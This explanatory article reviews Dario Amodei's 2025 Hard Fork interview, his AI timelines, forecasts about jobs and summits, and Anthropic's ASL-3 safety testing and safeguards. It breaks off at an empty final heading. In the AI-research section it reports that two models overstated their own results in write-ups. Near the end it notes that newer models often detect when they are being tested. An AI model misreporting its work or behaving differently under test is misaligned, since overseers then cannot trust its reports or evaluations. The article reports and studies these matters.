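# Dario Amodei's February 2025 Hard Fork interview on powerful AI, safety testing and the race with China

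## The interview and Amodei's complaint about the Paris summit

On 28 February 2025 The New York Times released an episode of its weekly technology podcast, *Hard Fork*, in which hosts Kevin Roose and Casey Newton interviewed Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Roose was a technology columnist at the newspaper, and Newton ran Platformer, a newsletter about technology companies. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Amodei had worked at Google Brain and then led the OpenAI team that built the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. In 2021 he and several OpenAI colleagues left to found Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models and has described AI safety as its purpose from the start.

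The episode is titled *Anthropic’s C.E.O. Dario Amodei on Surviving the A.I. Endgame* (2025) in the podcast feed, while the interview ran on YouTube under the milder title "Hopes and Fears for the Future of A.I." The published description lists the "brand-new" model Claude 3.7 Sonnet (which Anthropic had released four days earlier), the AI arms race with China, and Amodei's hopes and fears for the next two years. The feed entry also includes an unattributed line: "I'm just worried that it'll be a shock to people when it happens."

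### Powerful AI and the country of geniuses

On the episode's reading list The New York Times put an essay that Amodei had published in October 2024, and his vocabulary comes from there. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, wrote about "powerful AI" because he dislikes the more common term AGI, short for artificial general intelligence. He gave it six properties, which he repeated in January 2026 in a second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*:

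- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and produce difficult software from scratch.
- It has every interface open to a person who works remotely, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet, and it uses them more skilfully than the most capable humans.
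- It can take on a task of hours, days or weeks and finish it alone, asking for clarification where a good employee would.
- It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computing resources that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although the physical world or other software may hold them back.
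- The copies can pursue unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular work.

Amodei summarizes the list as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Much of the image's force comes from the last two properties, because millions of systems with a laureate's mind would amount to a population rather than one more laureate. In the 2026 essay, Amodei asked readers to imagine 50 million people appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, all far more capable than any Nobel winner or statesman and able to take ten mental steps for every one of ours. He then asked how a national security adviser should assess them.

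In the earlier essay, Amodei also rejected both the idea that such a country would transform the world in days, because experiments and hardware take time however clever their designers are, and the idea that extra intelligence would add little. Economists ask what one more unit of labour or capital yields when other inputs stay fixed (an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots), and he proposed asking the same about intelligence, field by field. Anyone testing his forecast has to consider all the properties in his definition together, because a model could beat the laureates at mathematics and still fall short if it could not work unsupervised for weeks. In October 2024 he thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, but that it might take much longer.

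### What happened in Paris

The AI Action Summit in Paris closed seventeen days before the episode came out. It was the third in a series, after summits at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024. According to TIME, governments began the series to coordinate action against threats from advanced AI.

Emmanuel Macron, the French president, wanted a different kind of meeting. In *France's AI Action Summit*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Laura Caroli interpreted the new name as a shift from safety to "action", by which the hosts meant getting AI adopted. Britain had capped the Bletchley Park summit at 100 people from 30 countries. France brought in more than 1,000 from over 100 countries, devoted the programme to investment, culture, the environment and access for poorer nations, and announced investment commitments of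 more than €109 billion. Caroli noted that the size of the gathering made consensus much harder, and the declaration contained few concrete actions.

The Paris summit's statement lists six priorities: wider access to AI; systems that are open, ethical, safe and trustworthy; innovation without concentrated markets; good effects on work; environmental sustainability; and international cooperation. Its signatories launched a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, and backed a network of observatories to study the job market. On safety, they praised the two earlier summits, took note of the voluntary commitments launched there, and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity". The statement doesn't use the word "risks" anywhere else, and it doesn't mention weapons, cyberattacks or people losing control of AI systems.

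CSIS counted 61 countries and blocs as signatories, but the copy of the official text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 60: 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission. China and India signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

Their reasons differed. A British spokesperson told the Financial Times that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little on the harder questions of national security, which is close to part of Amodei's own complaint. Downing Street also said, according to the Reuters report by Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill, that Britain signs what is in its national interest. The American government gave no immediate explanation. CSIS relayed reports that it objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to diversity and the environment, and Vice President JD Vance warned in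 his summit speech that hasty legislation could kill the technology.

### Three demands, and a warning about hindsight

On 11 February, as the summit ended, Anthropic published Amodei's assessment of it. He thanked the French government but called the meeting a "missed opportunity". He wrote that the world would have to treat AI as something like a new state full of highly intelligent people, possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. He wanted three matters at the top of the next summit's agenda.

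The first was that democracies should lead in AI and keep authoritarian countries from using it for military dominance, which meant paying far more attention to cybersecurity and the supply of chips and chip-making equipment. The second concerned two security risks, that terrorists or other groups would use AI to help make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that AI systems would act against their users' intentions. More than 16 developers of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, had committed to safety plans (Anthropic's is its Responsible Scaling Policy). Amodei wanted governments to enforce openness about those plans and to help measure the dangers, with outside evaluators taking part. The third was that governments should use their much larger resources to measure AI's economic effects and eventually make policy to share the gains, because a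 country of geniuses might bring the largest change to the labour market in history.

Amodei's complaint fits some parts of the declaration better than others. The signatories had agreed to a network of observatories on work, which is close to his first step of measuring AI's effects, but they had agreed to nothing on weapons or loss of control. The declaration was never likely to call for democracies to keep their lead in AI, because China was invited to sign it. Amodei's statement does not explain how one summit could both enlist China against shared dangers and organise the other participants to stay ahead of it.

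He was blunter on *Hard Fork*. In a partial transcript by the blogger Manton Reece, Amodei warns public officials and company leaders to be careful because people will look back in 2026 and 2027 at what they said. He admits that much of his own thinking is driven by not wanting to look like a fool, as well as by wanting the right outcome, and concludes, "I think at that conference, some people are going to look like fools."

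One can reconstruct the argument behind the jibe as follows. Powerful AI has a good chance of arriving within about two years, so those who hold office or run companies in that period have a duty to prepare, and to speak as if they might need to. Because the wait is so short, the public will be able to check what they said while many of them are still in their posts. This makes the remark different from most warnings about the distant future, whose authors and targets rarely live to see the result.

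This is also the argument's weakest step. Whether officials had a duty to prepare depends on the odds as they stood in February 2025. If the chance of powerful AI by 2027 was one in five, preparing was sensible even if it doesn't arrive by then. An official who had reasonable grounds for putting the chance much lower was not foolish, even if the forecast comes true. Amodei plainly knew that he could be the one embarrassed if his forecast was wrong. Even a correct forecast would not settle which of AI's effects a two-day summit should address.

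### Other verdicts on the summit

Amodei's critics disagree with him about those priorities. Two days after the summit, in *The Paris AI Summit*, an article for Oxford University's AI ethics blog, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green called the declaration "a welcome shift" away from the talk of existential threats at Bletchley Park. They preferred its attention to human rights, sustainability, inclusion and the future of work. In their view, AI that serves workers requires competition law, incentives for tools that assist employees, strong unions, and regulators who stop treating every other issue as a part of safety. They also took up Vance's point that calls for safety rules often come from large companies that would gain if regulation kept smaller rivals out. Anthropic is open to that suspicion, but a suspicion about its motives is not evidence about whether the danger is real. The article gives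 no estimate of how soon powerful AI might arrive, so it doesn't directly address Amodei's forecast. A reader who gives that forecast even moderate weight will find it hard to welcome a declaration that omits weapons and control.

They too called Paris a missed opportunity, but because democracies had not agreed on a common approach to regulation. Müller and Spielkamp, writing for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, also used the phrase in *AI Action Summit in Paris*. They regretted that governments had encouraged ever larger models and data centres instead of confronting the environmental cost and the power of a few technology firms. Amodei, whose company builds large models, was unlikely to share that objection.

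Others shared Amodei's reasons for disappointment. CSIS reported that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, Zvi Mowshowitz called a leaked copy "a betrayal of the previous two summits", saying it omitted safeguards, transparency, catastrophic risk and even earlier commitments. He overstated the omissions, since the official text mentions transparency and the earlier commitments, if only in passing, but he was right about catastrophic risk. Caroli added that many of the companies that had promised safety frameworks in Seoul had produced them by the time of the summit, but none presented its framework there, and they used the event to show off new products.

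In January 2026, Amodei blamed the change of mood partly on people who shared his worries. He wrote that some of the least sensible people had dominated the debate about AI risk in 2023 and 2024, and that their quasi-religious language had made a backlash inevitable. He added that the opportunity in AI was now driving many political decisions.

### New Delhi and the Paris Call

The "next international summit" in Amodei's statement was the AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. It was the first in the series to be held in the Global South, according to Nolan's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). This time the United States and the United Kingdom signed the declaration, as did China and Russia, according to ThePrint (2026). The signatories were 86 countries and two international organisations according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit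 urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), and 89 countries and the EU a few days later according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026).

The signatories organized their declaration around seven pillars, including skills, access, scientific discovery, economic growth, and trustworthy and energy-efficient systems. This breadth came at the expense of detail. They called secure and robust AI "foundational" but, as Daily Sabah reported, made no concrete commitments and pointed to voluntary initiatives. Of Amodei's three demands, they came closest to meeting the one for sharing the economic benefits, which they endorsed as a principle.

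Security became the main topic again nine months later, at a much smaller meeting. On 9 November 2026 Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, to agree the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Amodei joined remotely, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. By the next day, the list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) had nine governments and nine companies. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined, and the Japanese company Sakana AI no longer appeared.

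The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and named the dangers that the 2025 declaration had left out: cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. Developers committed to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks, building in ways to shut models down, even during training, and supporting independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Amodei had asked for much of this under security, but he wanted governments to enforce it. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc pointed out that it contains no shared limits on risk. The Call also contains nothing on chips, jobs or keeping democracies ahead in AI. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, took part in the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta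 did not sign.

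## How soon powerful AI would arrive and what it would do to jobs

Amodei's remark about people looking like fools depends on his dates, and he held some of them much more firmly than others. In its Paris statement, Anthropic had said powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would almost certainly arrive by 2030. A day later, on stage in Paris with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, Amodei said his "guess" was that a model able to do anything a person can do remotely, at a Nobel laureate's level across many fields, would arrive in 2026 or 2027, according to the transcript in Gee (2026), *Letters #314/315*. If no such model exists by the end of 2027, his guess will have been wrong, but only its absence at the end of 2030 would contradict the forecast he called almost certain.

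Hassabis gave a 50% chance within five years and said he and Amodei did not disagree much. When the interviewer asked what to watch for, Amodei said his dates would be on track if AI was raising the productivity of AI development by 50% or even 100% by the end of 2025. If the gain was much smaller, he would shift towards Hassabis's view.

### Why he expected it so soon

Amodei's argument starts with scaling: models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power and data. In *Dario Amodei*, from February 2026, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had held the same hypothesis since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He thinks new methods matter little compared with a few basic inputs: computing power, the amount and breadth of the data, the length of training, a goal that still works at enormous scale, and some engineering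 to keep the calculations stable. Developers first saw the pattern in pre-training, where a model learns to predict text. Amodei says it now also holds for reinforcement learning, where training rewards the model for reaching a goal such as a correct answer. Each doubling of training time adds roughly the same number of points to scores on mathematics contests. Steady progress therefore needs inputs that keep multiplying, and a shortage of chips or money could slow it even if the hypothesis is right.

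Amodei also sees few convincing obstacles. Patel's main objection was that models don't learn on the job. He said his human video editors spend months learning his tastes, while a model does a seven-out-of-ten job on the first day and doesn't improve. Amodei replied that a model can already take in a million words or so at once, which would take a person days or weeks to read, and that developers are working on longer memories. He had gone further in a July 2025 podcast, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), saying that ten million Nobel-class minds that could never read a new textbook would still make many breakthroughs in biology. He added that reasoning had looked like a fundamental barrier two years before, until reinforcement learning overcame it.

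Amodei's remaining doubt is about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a discovery on the scale of the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Hassabis gives this problem much more weight. At Davos in January 2026, he said that code and mathematics are easier to automate because a computer can verify the result, whereas someone has to test a new chemical compound in a laboratory. He thought coming up with the right question or theory was harder still. This seems a more serious objection than Patel's, because a Nobel Prize in science usually rewards that kind of work.

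The dates are so early because of the last part of the argument, a feedback loop in which models that are good at programming and AI research help to build the next models, which are better at both. In a passage of his January 2026 essay that Lockwood quotes, Amodei wrote that AI might be one to two years from building its successor autonomously. He admits that making chips and training models take time that AI cannot easily shorten.

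### One sixteenth of the way there

Amodei thinks people underrate such a process because they misjudge exponential growth. His example in July 2025 was a quantity that doubles every six months. It doubles four times in two years, so two years before reaching its target it is at only one sixteenth of it. It covers the second half of the distance in the last six months.

A straight-line forecast would be badly wrong here. In the six months before the two-year mark, the quantity rose from 1/32 to 1/16 of the target. At that rate of 1/32 every six months, the remaining 30/32 would take another 15 years.

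The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the target is known and that the doubling will continue. Nobody has a scale on which powerful AI is 100%. If each doubling starts to take a year, the two years become four, and a curve that is about to flatten can look the same at one sixteenth of the target as one that isn't. Revenue is easier to measure, and Anthropic's went from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to roughly $10 billion in 2025.

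### How the forecast moved

In July 2025 Amodei put the chance that models would stop improving within two years at "maybe 20 or 25%". If that happened, he said, his warnings would look silly and he would be fine with people making fun of him. A risk that large is hard to reconcile with near-certainty about 2030, unless he expected most such stalls to be short. In June 2026, eleven months into that period, he was still reporting gains.

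At Davos the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, asked Amodei whhe​ther he stood by his prediction of 2026 or 2027. He said he didn't think the prediction would turn out to be "that far off", and that he could easily see powerful AI taking a few years, but not longer. A few weeks later he told Patel there was a 90% chance of a country of geniuses within ten years, a figure he raised to 95 or 99% later in the interview. He put the chance of it arriving in one to two years, "maybe more like one to three", at about 50/50. One to three years from February 2026 means 2027 to early 2029. His best guess had moved about a year later, which is roughly the error he had said would not surprise him.

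By his own test, he should perhaps have moved further. He told Patel that coding models were speeding up work by 15 to 20% overall, compared with about 5% six months earlier. So the gain was growing, but at the end of 2025 it was well short of the 50% he had named in Paris. *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a Bloomberg interview, puts it at 20 to 30% by June. These are his own estimates of something difficult to measure, but he had no obvious reason to make them low.

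### Ninety percent of code

In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York, Amodei made the narrower prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, or by September at the latest. After the deadline passed, he said this was true at Anthropic and several companies it worked with, though he conceded that it was true of many of Anthropic's teams but not all.

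His fuller defence came in the interview with Patel. People had taken him to mean that 90% of software engineers would be unnecessary, he said, when the share of lines written by AI is "a very weak criterion". He set out a series of milestones:

- AI writes 90% of the lines of code, and later all of them.
- AI does 90% of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, including testing, setting up computers and writing memos, and later all of today's tasks.
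- Demand for software engineers falls by 90%, which he expects to happen eventually.

Amodei gave this list after Patel objected that lines of code are a poor measure of productivity, since compilers, which translate code for machines, have long written every line the machine runs. Amodei agreed, and Patel then asked where the productivity was, citing a 2025 study in which experienced developers felt faster with AI tools but got about 20% less done. Amodei replied that Anthropic has no time for tools that merely feel productive and that the improvement there was unmistakable.

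Mowshowitz judged the prediction "still clearly wrong", mostly because Amodei had overestimated how fast other companies would adopt the tools, but less wrong than the views of people who had expected little from AI coding. Fortune (2026) judged it largely true of Anthropic. Both judgments seem right, because Anthropic builds the tools and has strong reasons to use them, so the share of its code written by AI was a poor guide to the share at other companies. By June 2026 Amodei was saying that AI wrote all or almost all of Anthropic's code, and the company still employed software engineers.

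### The definition against late 2026

The evidence differs sharply from one part of Amodei's definition to the next.

Models advanced early in subjects where a computer can check the answer. In July 2025, according to the transcript from The Singju Post, Amodei judged them close to a high professional level in mathematics and code. By June 2026, in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said Claude was getting good at drug design and computational chemistry, which he knows to be hard from his years as a biologist. He also said Claude was not yet better than he was at writing, another field in the definition. He was judging his own company's product, but his admission about writing makes the praise easier to believe.

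When Amodei spoke to Patel, AI models were quickly getting better at using a computer the way a remote worker does. He recalled that scores on OSWorld, a test of operating ordinary software, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in fifteen months, but he thought the models still had to become more reliable.

Amodei's own evidence on whether models can work alone comes mostly from programming. At Davos in January 2026, he thought models might be able to do most or all of a software engineer's work from start to finish in six to twelve months, between July 2026 and January 2027. In June he still described them mainly as making Anthropic's engineers more productive.

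Models did worst at invention in AI research, which his feedback loop relies on. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, which makes their scores hard to interpret. The test covers only one invention, and models may help research a great deal by running experiments that people design. Still, AI that autonomously builds its successor would presumably need to pass tests like this one.

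The remaining conditions, millions of fast copies that can collaborate, multiply what a single copy can do but cannot make up for judgement that every copy lacks. In February 2026 Amodei said that if the country of geniuses existed, everyone in Washington would know it. On this evidence, AI still falls short of the full definition, though his original guess allows another year.

### Half of entry-level office jobs

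Neither the episode description from The New York Times nor the passage that Reece transcribed mentions jobs. Amodei made his best-known forecast about employment later, in May 2025, when he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20% within one to five years. He named technology, finance, law and consulting as fields that could be affected, and said that companies and governments should stop "sugar-coating" what was coming.

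Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, objected within weeks. Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO is Wrong, AI Won't Eliminate Half of White-Collar Jobs* quotes his central claim: "Whenever companies are more productive, they hire more people." By May 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he was calling the 50% figure "ridiculous", accusing fellow chief executives of a God complex, and estimating that AI had created more than half a million jobs. In July he added that a job has a purpose made up of many tasks, so automating some of them does not eliminate the job.

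Amodei accepts a good part of this. On stage with Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase in May 2026, he invoked the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, treated this as a change of story and wondered whether new evidence or political pressure explained it. Fortune (2026) went too far in July when it wrote that Amodei had walked the prediction back. According to the published summary of a Bloomberg film, *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), he repeated the forecast in June and told critics such as Huang that he was calling on society to respond, not marketing doom. In the extended interview he called the 50% "an order of magnitude for how crazy things could be" and said his level of concern was the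 same.

Amodei replies that Huang's economics applies only to a stage. If AI does a share *a* of a job in almost no time, each worker can produce 1/(1 − *a*) times as much, which is 10 times as much when *a* is 90% and 100 times as much when it is 99%. The number of people in work then stays the same only if customers buy 10 times as much of the service, then 100 times. They might do so for legal advice, which many people need and cannot afford, but it is harder to imagine for payroll. When *a* reaches 100%, extra demand creates no jobs in that occupation, and people need new kinds of work. Huang's point about purpose holds only while there is some part of a job's purpose that AI cannot fulfil.

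Economies have managed such changes before, as when farm workers moved to factories and then offices. Amodei accepts this but fears that AI will advance too quickly for people to adapt. His argument therefore depends on automation being both nearly complete and very fast, and it was neither when he gave his warning in May 2025, as he acknowledged at Davos.

The employment figures so far don't clearly support either man's view. Transformer's *AI unemployment discourse is heating up* cited a finding by the investment firm SignalFire that large technology companies cut their hiring of new graduates by 25% in 2024. At Davos, though, Minton Beddoes said the studies she had seen attributed the weaker American job market to excess hiring after the pandemic. Hassabis thought he sensed a slowdown in junior hiring.

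Call centres offer a better test, because chatbots do much the same work. The data firm Revelio Labs found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots, which suggests but doesn't prove that chatbots caused it. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who moved on found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. But contact centres and similar firms in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, The Straits Times reported in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026).

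A fall of 5.3% in almost three years is far smaller than the half Amodei warned of, but his one to five years run until May 2030, so it is too early to say he was wrong. The fall also conflicts with Huang's rule that companies hire more when they become more productive, because productivity in this industry should have risen.

### Why ability and adoption move at different speeds

At Davos, Amodei noted that his forecasts appear inconsistent. He predicted that AI may be better than people at everything in one or two years, but that only half of entry-level office jobs would disappear in up to five years. He attributed the difference to the lag between what a model can do and what employers do with it.

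To explain that lag, he told Patel that a programmer at a start-up can install Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in minutes. At a large company, lawyers and security staff must approve it, executives must justify spending perhaps $50 million, and managers must get 3,000 developers using it. The company must also change old software to work with the tool. Programmers enjoy trying new tools, as he and John Collison discussed on the podcast Cheeky Pint, so other professions will probably adopt AI more slowly.

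Patel suspects that "diffusion", the economists' word for this spread, is an excuse for what models can't do. Companies routinely hire people even though new employees need months to settle in and may turn out badly. An AI can read a firm's entire message history in minutes, and the firm can copy one that has proved itself. He argues that if models were as good as employees, adopting them should be easier than hiring.

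Some of the delay surely comes from the models, and Amodei told Patel that their unreliable use of computers was holding back deployment. But Anthropic's own spending reflects Amodei's view of adoption. He was fairly confident about when the geniuses would arrive but much less sure when customers would pay for them. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year, and another two years of that would have justified buying about $1 trillion of computing power a year from the end of 2027. Amodei declined to plan for that growth because, if it fell short, even $800 billion in revenue would have left the company bankrupt.

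Almost any missing effect on jobs can be blamed on slow adoption, so the best place to look is where adoption is fastest, which is probably Anthropic. In January 2026 Amodei said he could foresee the company needing fewer junior and mid-level staff. In June he reported early signs that for some engineers it was better to let the AI do the work than to have it assist them, while demand was growing for engineers who also deal with customers. He said not everyone would be able to move from one role to the other.

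## Anthropic's safety testing and the warning about the next models

A model that knew as much biology as a Nobel laureate could help cure diseases, but it could also help someone make a biological weapon. This danger could arrive well before powerful AI, because a model doesn't have to surpass laureates to help someone with an undergraduate degree. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the topics listed in the *Hard Fork* episode's description, had just brought the danger closer. Anthropic described how it trained and tested the model in its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*. There, the company judged its existing safeguards sufficient for this model but saw "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards".

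### The policy in February 2025

ASL stands for AI Safety Level, a term from the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic first issued in September 2023. In the version that applied at the time of the interview, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It named certain abilities in advance as capability thresholds and stated which safeguards a model would need on reaching each one. There were two:

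- **Weapons.** The model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.
- **AI research.** The model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speed up the scaling of AI models.

Anthropic also kept watch on cyberattacks but set no threshold for them, partly because the same abilities might help defenders.

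A model needed full testing if it was notably more capable than the last one tested this way. Anthropic defined that as a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better training methods, or six months of improvements in getting the most out of a model. Testers had to assume that attackers might steal the model or trick it into ignoring its rules, so they worked with versions without safety training. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decided whether the model was far enough below the thresholds. Before release they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors.

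Under the policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was well below it. If the stronger safeguards weren't ready, the company had to find interim measures that gave the same assurance or withdraw the model. If a model needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic also promised to pause the training of any model at least as capable until that security was in place.

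### What ASL-3 adds

Until May 2025 Anthropic released all its models under ASL-2. To limit misuse, it trained them to refuse dangerous requests, enforced usage rules and scanned automatically for violations. ASL-3 safeguards must also withstand persistent attempts to get around them. Anthropic worries most about "universal jailbreaks", prompting methods that reliably defeat a model's safeguards, because making a weapon would take long and repeated help rather than one answer. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the main new defence is a set of classifiers, separate language models that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of harmful information. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also added slower monitoring after the fact, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and a procedure for retraining the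 classifiers on new attacks.

The other half of ASL-3 is meant to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who stole them could run the model without the classifiers. ASL-2 security should stop most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 security should also stop organised criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but it is not meant to stop a state that specifically targets Anthropic. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes more than 100 controls. For example, an employee who needs access to the weights must get a second person's approval, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are so large, this limit should give staff time to notice a theft.

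### How anyone measures uplift

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with a model's help than with ordinary sources such as web search. Anthropic uses several kinds of test to estimate uplift for biological misuse.

An uplift trial matches the policy's wording most closely. Two groups have a limited time to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon. One can use only the internet, while the other also has a version of Claude without safeguards. Specialists then grade both sets of plans. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) notes that a 2023 experiment with a similar design found no significant difference between the groups. Anthropic's own trials with later models did find one.

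Such a trial can show that a model improves the plans novices write, but not that they could carry them out, which would take materials, persistence and the practical laboratory skill that scientists rarely write down. In 2024 Anthropic tried to test that skill directly by giving eight people basic laboratory tasks, some with Claude's help and some with only the internet. It found no uplift. But everyone did surprisingly well, including those without Claude, which the company took as a hint that practical skill may be a weaker barrier than many suppose. The study was too small and its tasks too basic to settle the matter, and because novices did well without Claude, there was little room for it to help. Anthropic later co-sponsored a larger laboratory study.

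In expert probing, biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte spend three days questioning a model and looking for errors that would ruin a real attempt. They can catch weaknesses that a marking scheme wouldn't cover, but the test has no pass mark and the result depends on their judgement.

Knowledge tests are easy to run and repeat. A low score is reassuring because a model can hardly pass on knowledge it lacks, but a high score is weak evidence that a novice could use the knowledge. The tests also become less useful as models improve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its predecessor had both already beaten the human baseline on a virology test with images, so passing it no longer distinguished a safe model from a dangerous one. Anthropic also gives models long tasks that require many linked steps with software tools. These test more than recall, but they still take place on a computer.

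Few other companies were running human uplift trials, the most direct of these tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and lists such a trial only for Anthropic.

### Why Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed at ASL-2

Anthropic ran two uplift trials for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, giving participants 12 hours over two days. Outside contractors scored 24% on average without the model and 50% with it, and Anthropic employees scored 27% and 57%. In both groups, access to the model multiplied the average score by about 2.1. Based on its analysis of the threat, Anthropic had set the acceptable limit at 2.8 times and the point of significant extra risk at 5 times. One employee scored 91%, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice.

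The other evidence was mixed. Some of the specialists thought the model made too many critical errors to guide anyone through the whole process, while others saw notable improvement in parts of it. The model scored 69.7% on a long virology task, where Anthropic would rule out ASL-3 abilities below 50% and infer them above 80%. Anthropic concluded that the model was still "sufficiently far away" from the threshold.

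Anthropic warned about the next model because Claude 3.7 had improved in every area it tested and some of the tests could no longer rule out dangerous capabilities. *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7*, a blog review of the release, took the system card to mean that things looked good for now but "we are rapidly approaching the danger zone". Anthropic was more careful, forecasting a decision about safeguards, which could happen without anyone misusing a model.

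### Claude Opus 4, three months later

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. In the new uplift trial, groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to write their plans, and Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports average scores of 25% with the internet alone, 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4, an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Every participant still made at least one critical error.

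| Test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | 2.1 times, later 1.53 | 2.53 times | Up to 2.8 acceptable; 5 or more a significant extra risk |
| Long virology tasks | 69.7% | 83% and 72% on two tasks | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out; above 80% points to it |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |
| Expert probing | Critical errors | More risk in some areas, but critical errors remained | None |

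Claude 3.7 Sonnet has two uplift figures because Deloitte revised its marking scheme between the trials. The improvement from using the model fell from about 110% to 53% under the new scheme, although the model hadn't changed. This is a reason not to treat these ratios as precise.

The uplift of 2.53 times was within the limit of 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable, but the averages had margins of 13 percentage points either way. If the true scores were 20% without the model and 65% with it, both well within those margins, the uplift would be 3.25 times, which is above the limit. Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3. It also had the 83% score on one virology task, and reports from several outside testers that Opus 4 performed differently in kind from any model they had seen.

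Anthropic distinguishes between tests that rule an ability out and tests that rule it in. Most of its tests are of the first kind. A model that fails one is below the threshold, but a model that passes may be on either side of it. Ruling an ability in takes harder tests, usually with people. If the testers had thought there was a 10% chance that Opus 4 had crossed the weapons threshold, they could have correctly said that they couldn't rule this out, but not that they had found the model dangerous. Anthropic said only that it couldn't rule it out, and called ASL-3 a "precautionary, provisional action" that it might reverse after more testing.

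Under the policy's rule on burden of proof, the weaker statement was enough to require ASL-3, so the February warning came true within three months. But the label on Opus 4 is poor evidence that the warning was justified, because Anthropic had decided after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections even if it hadn't yet found them necessary, partly to gain practice in running them. The rise from 1.53 to 2.53 under the same marking scheme is better evidence, since it suggests that the models were approaching the threshold as fast as Anthropic had feared.

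Despite more testing, Anthropic still said in September 2025 that it could not rule out that the Opus 4 family was dangerous. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was also becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. Newer models also often detect that they may be in a test, which makes their results harder to interpret.

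### A company that marks its own work

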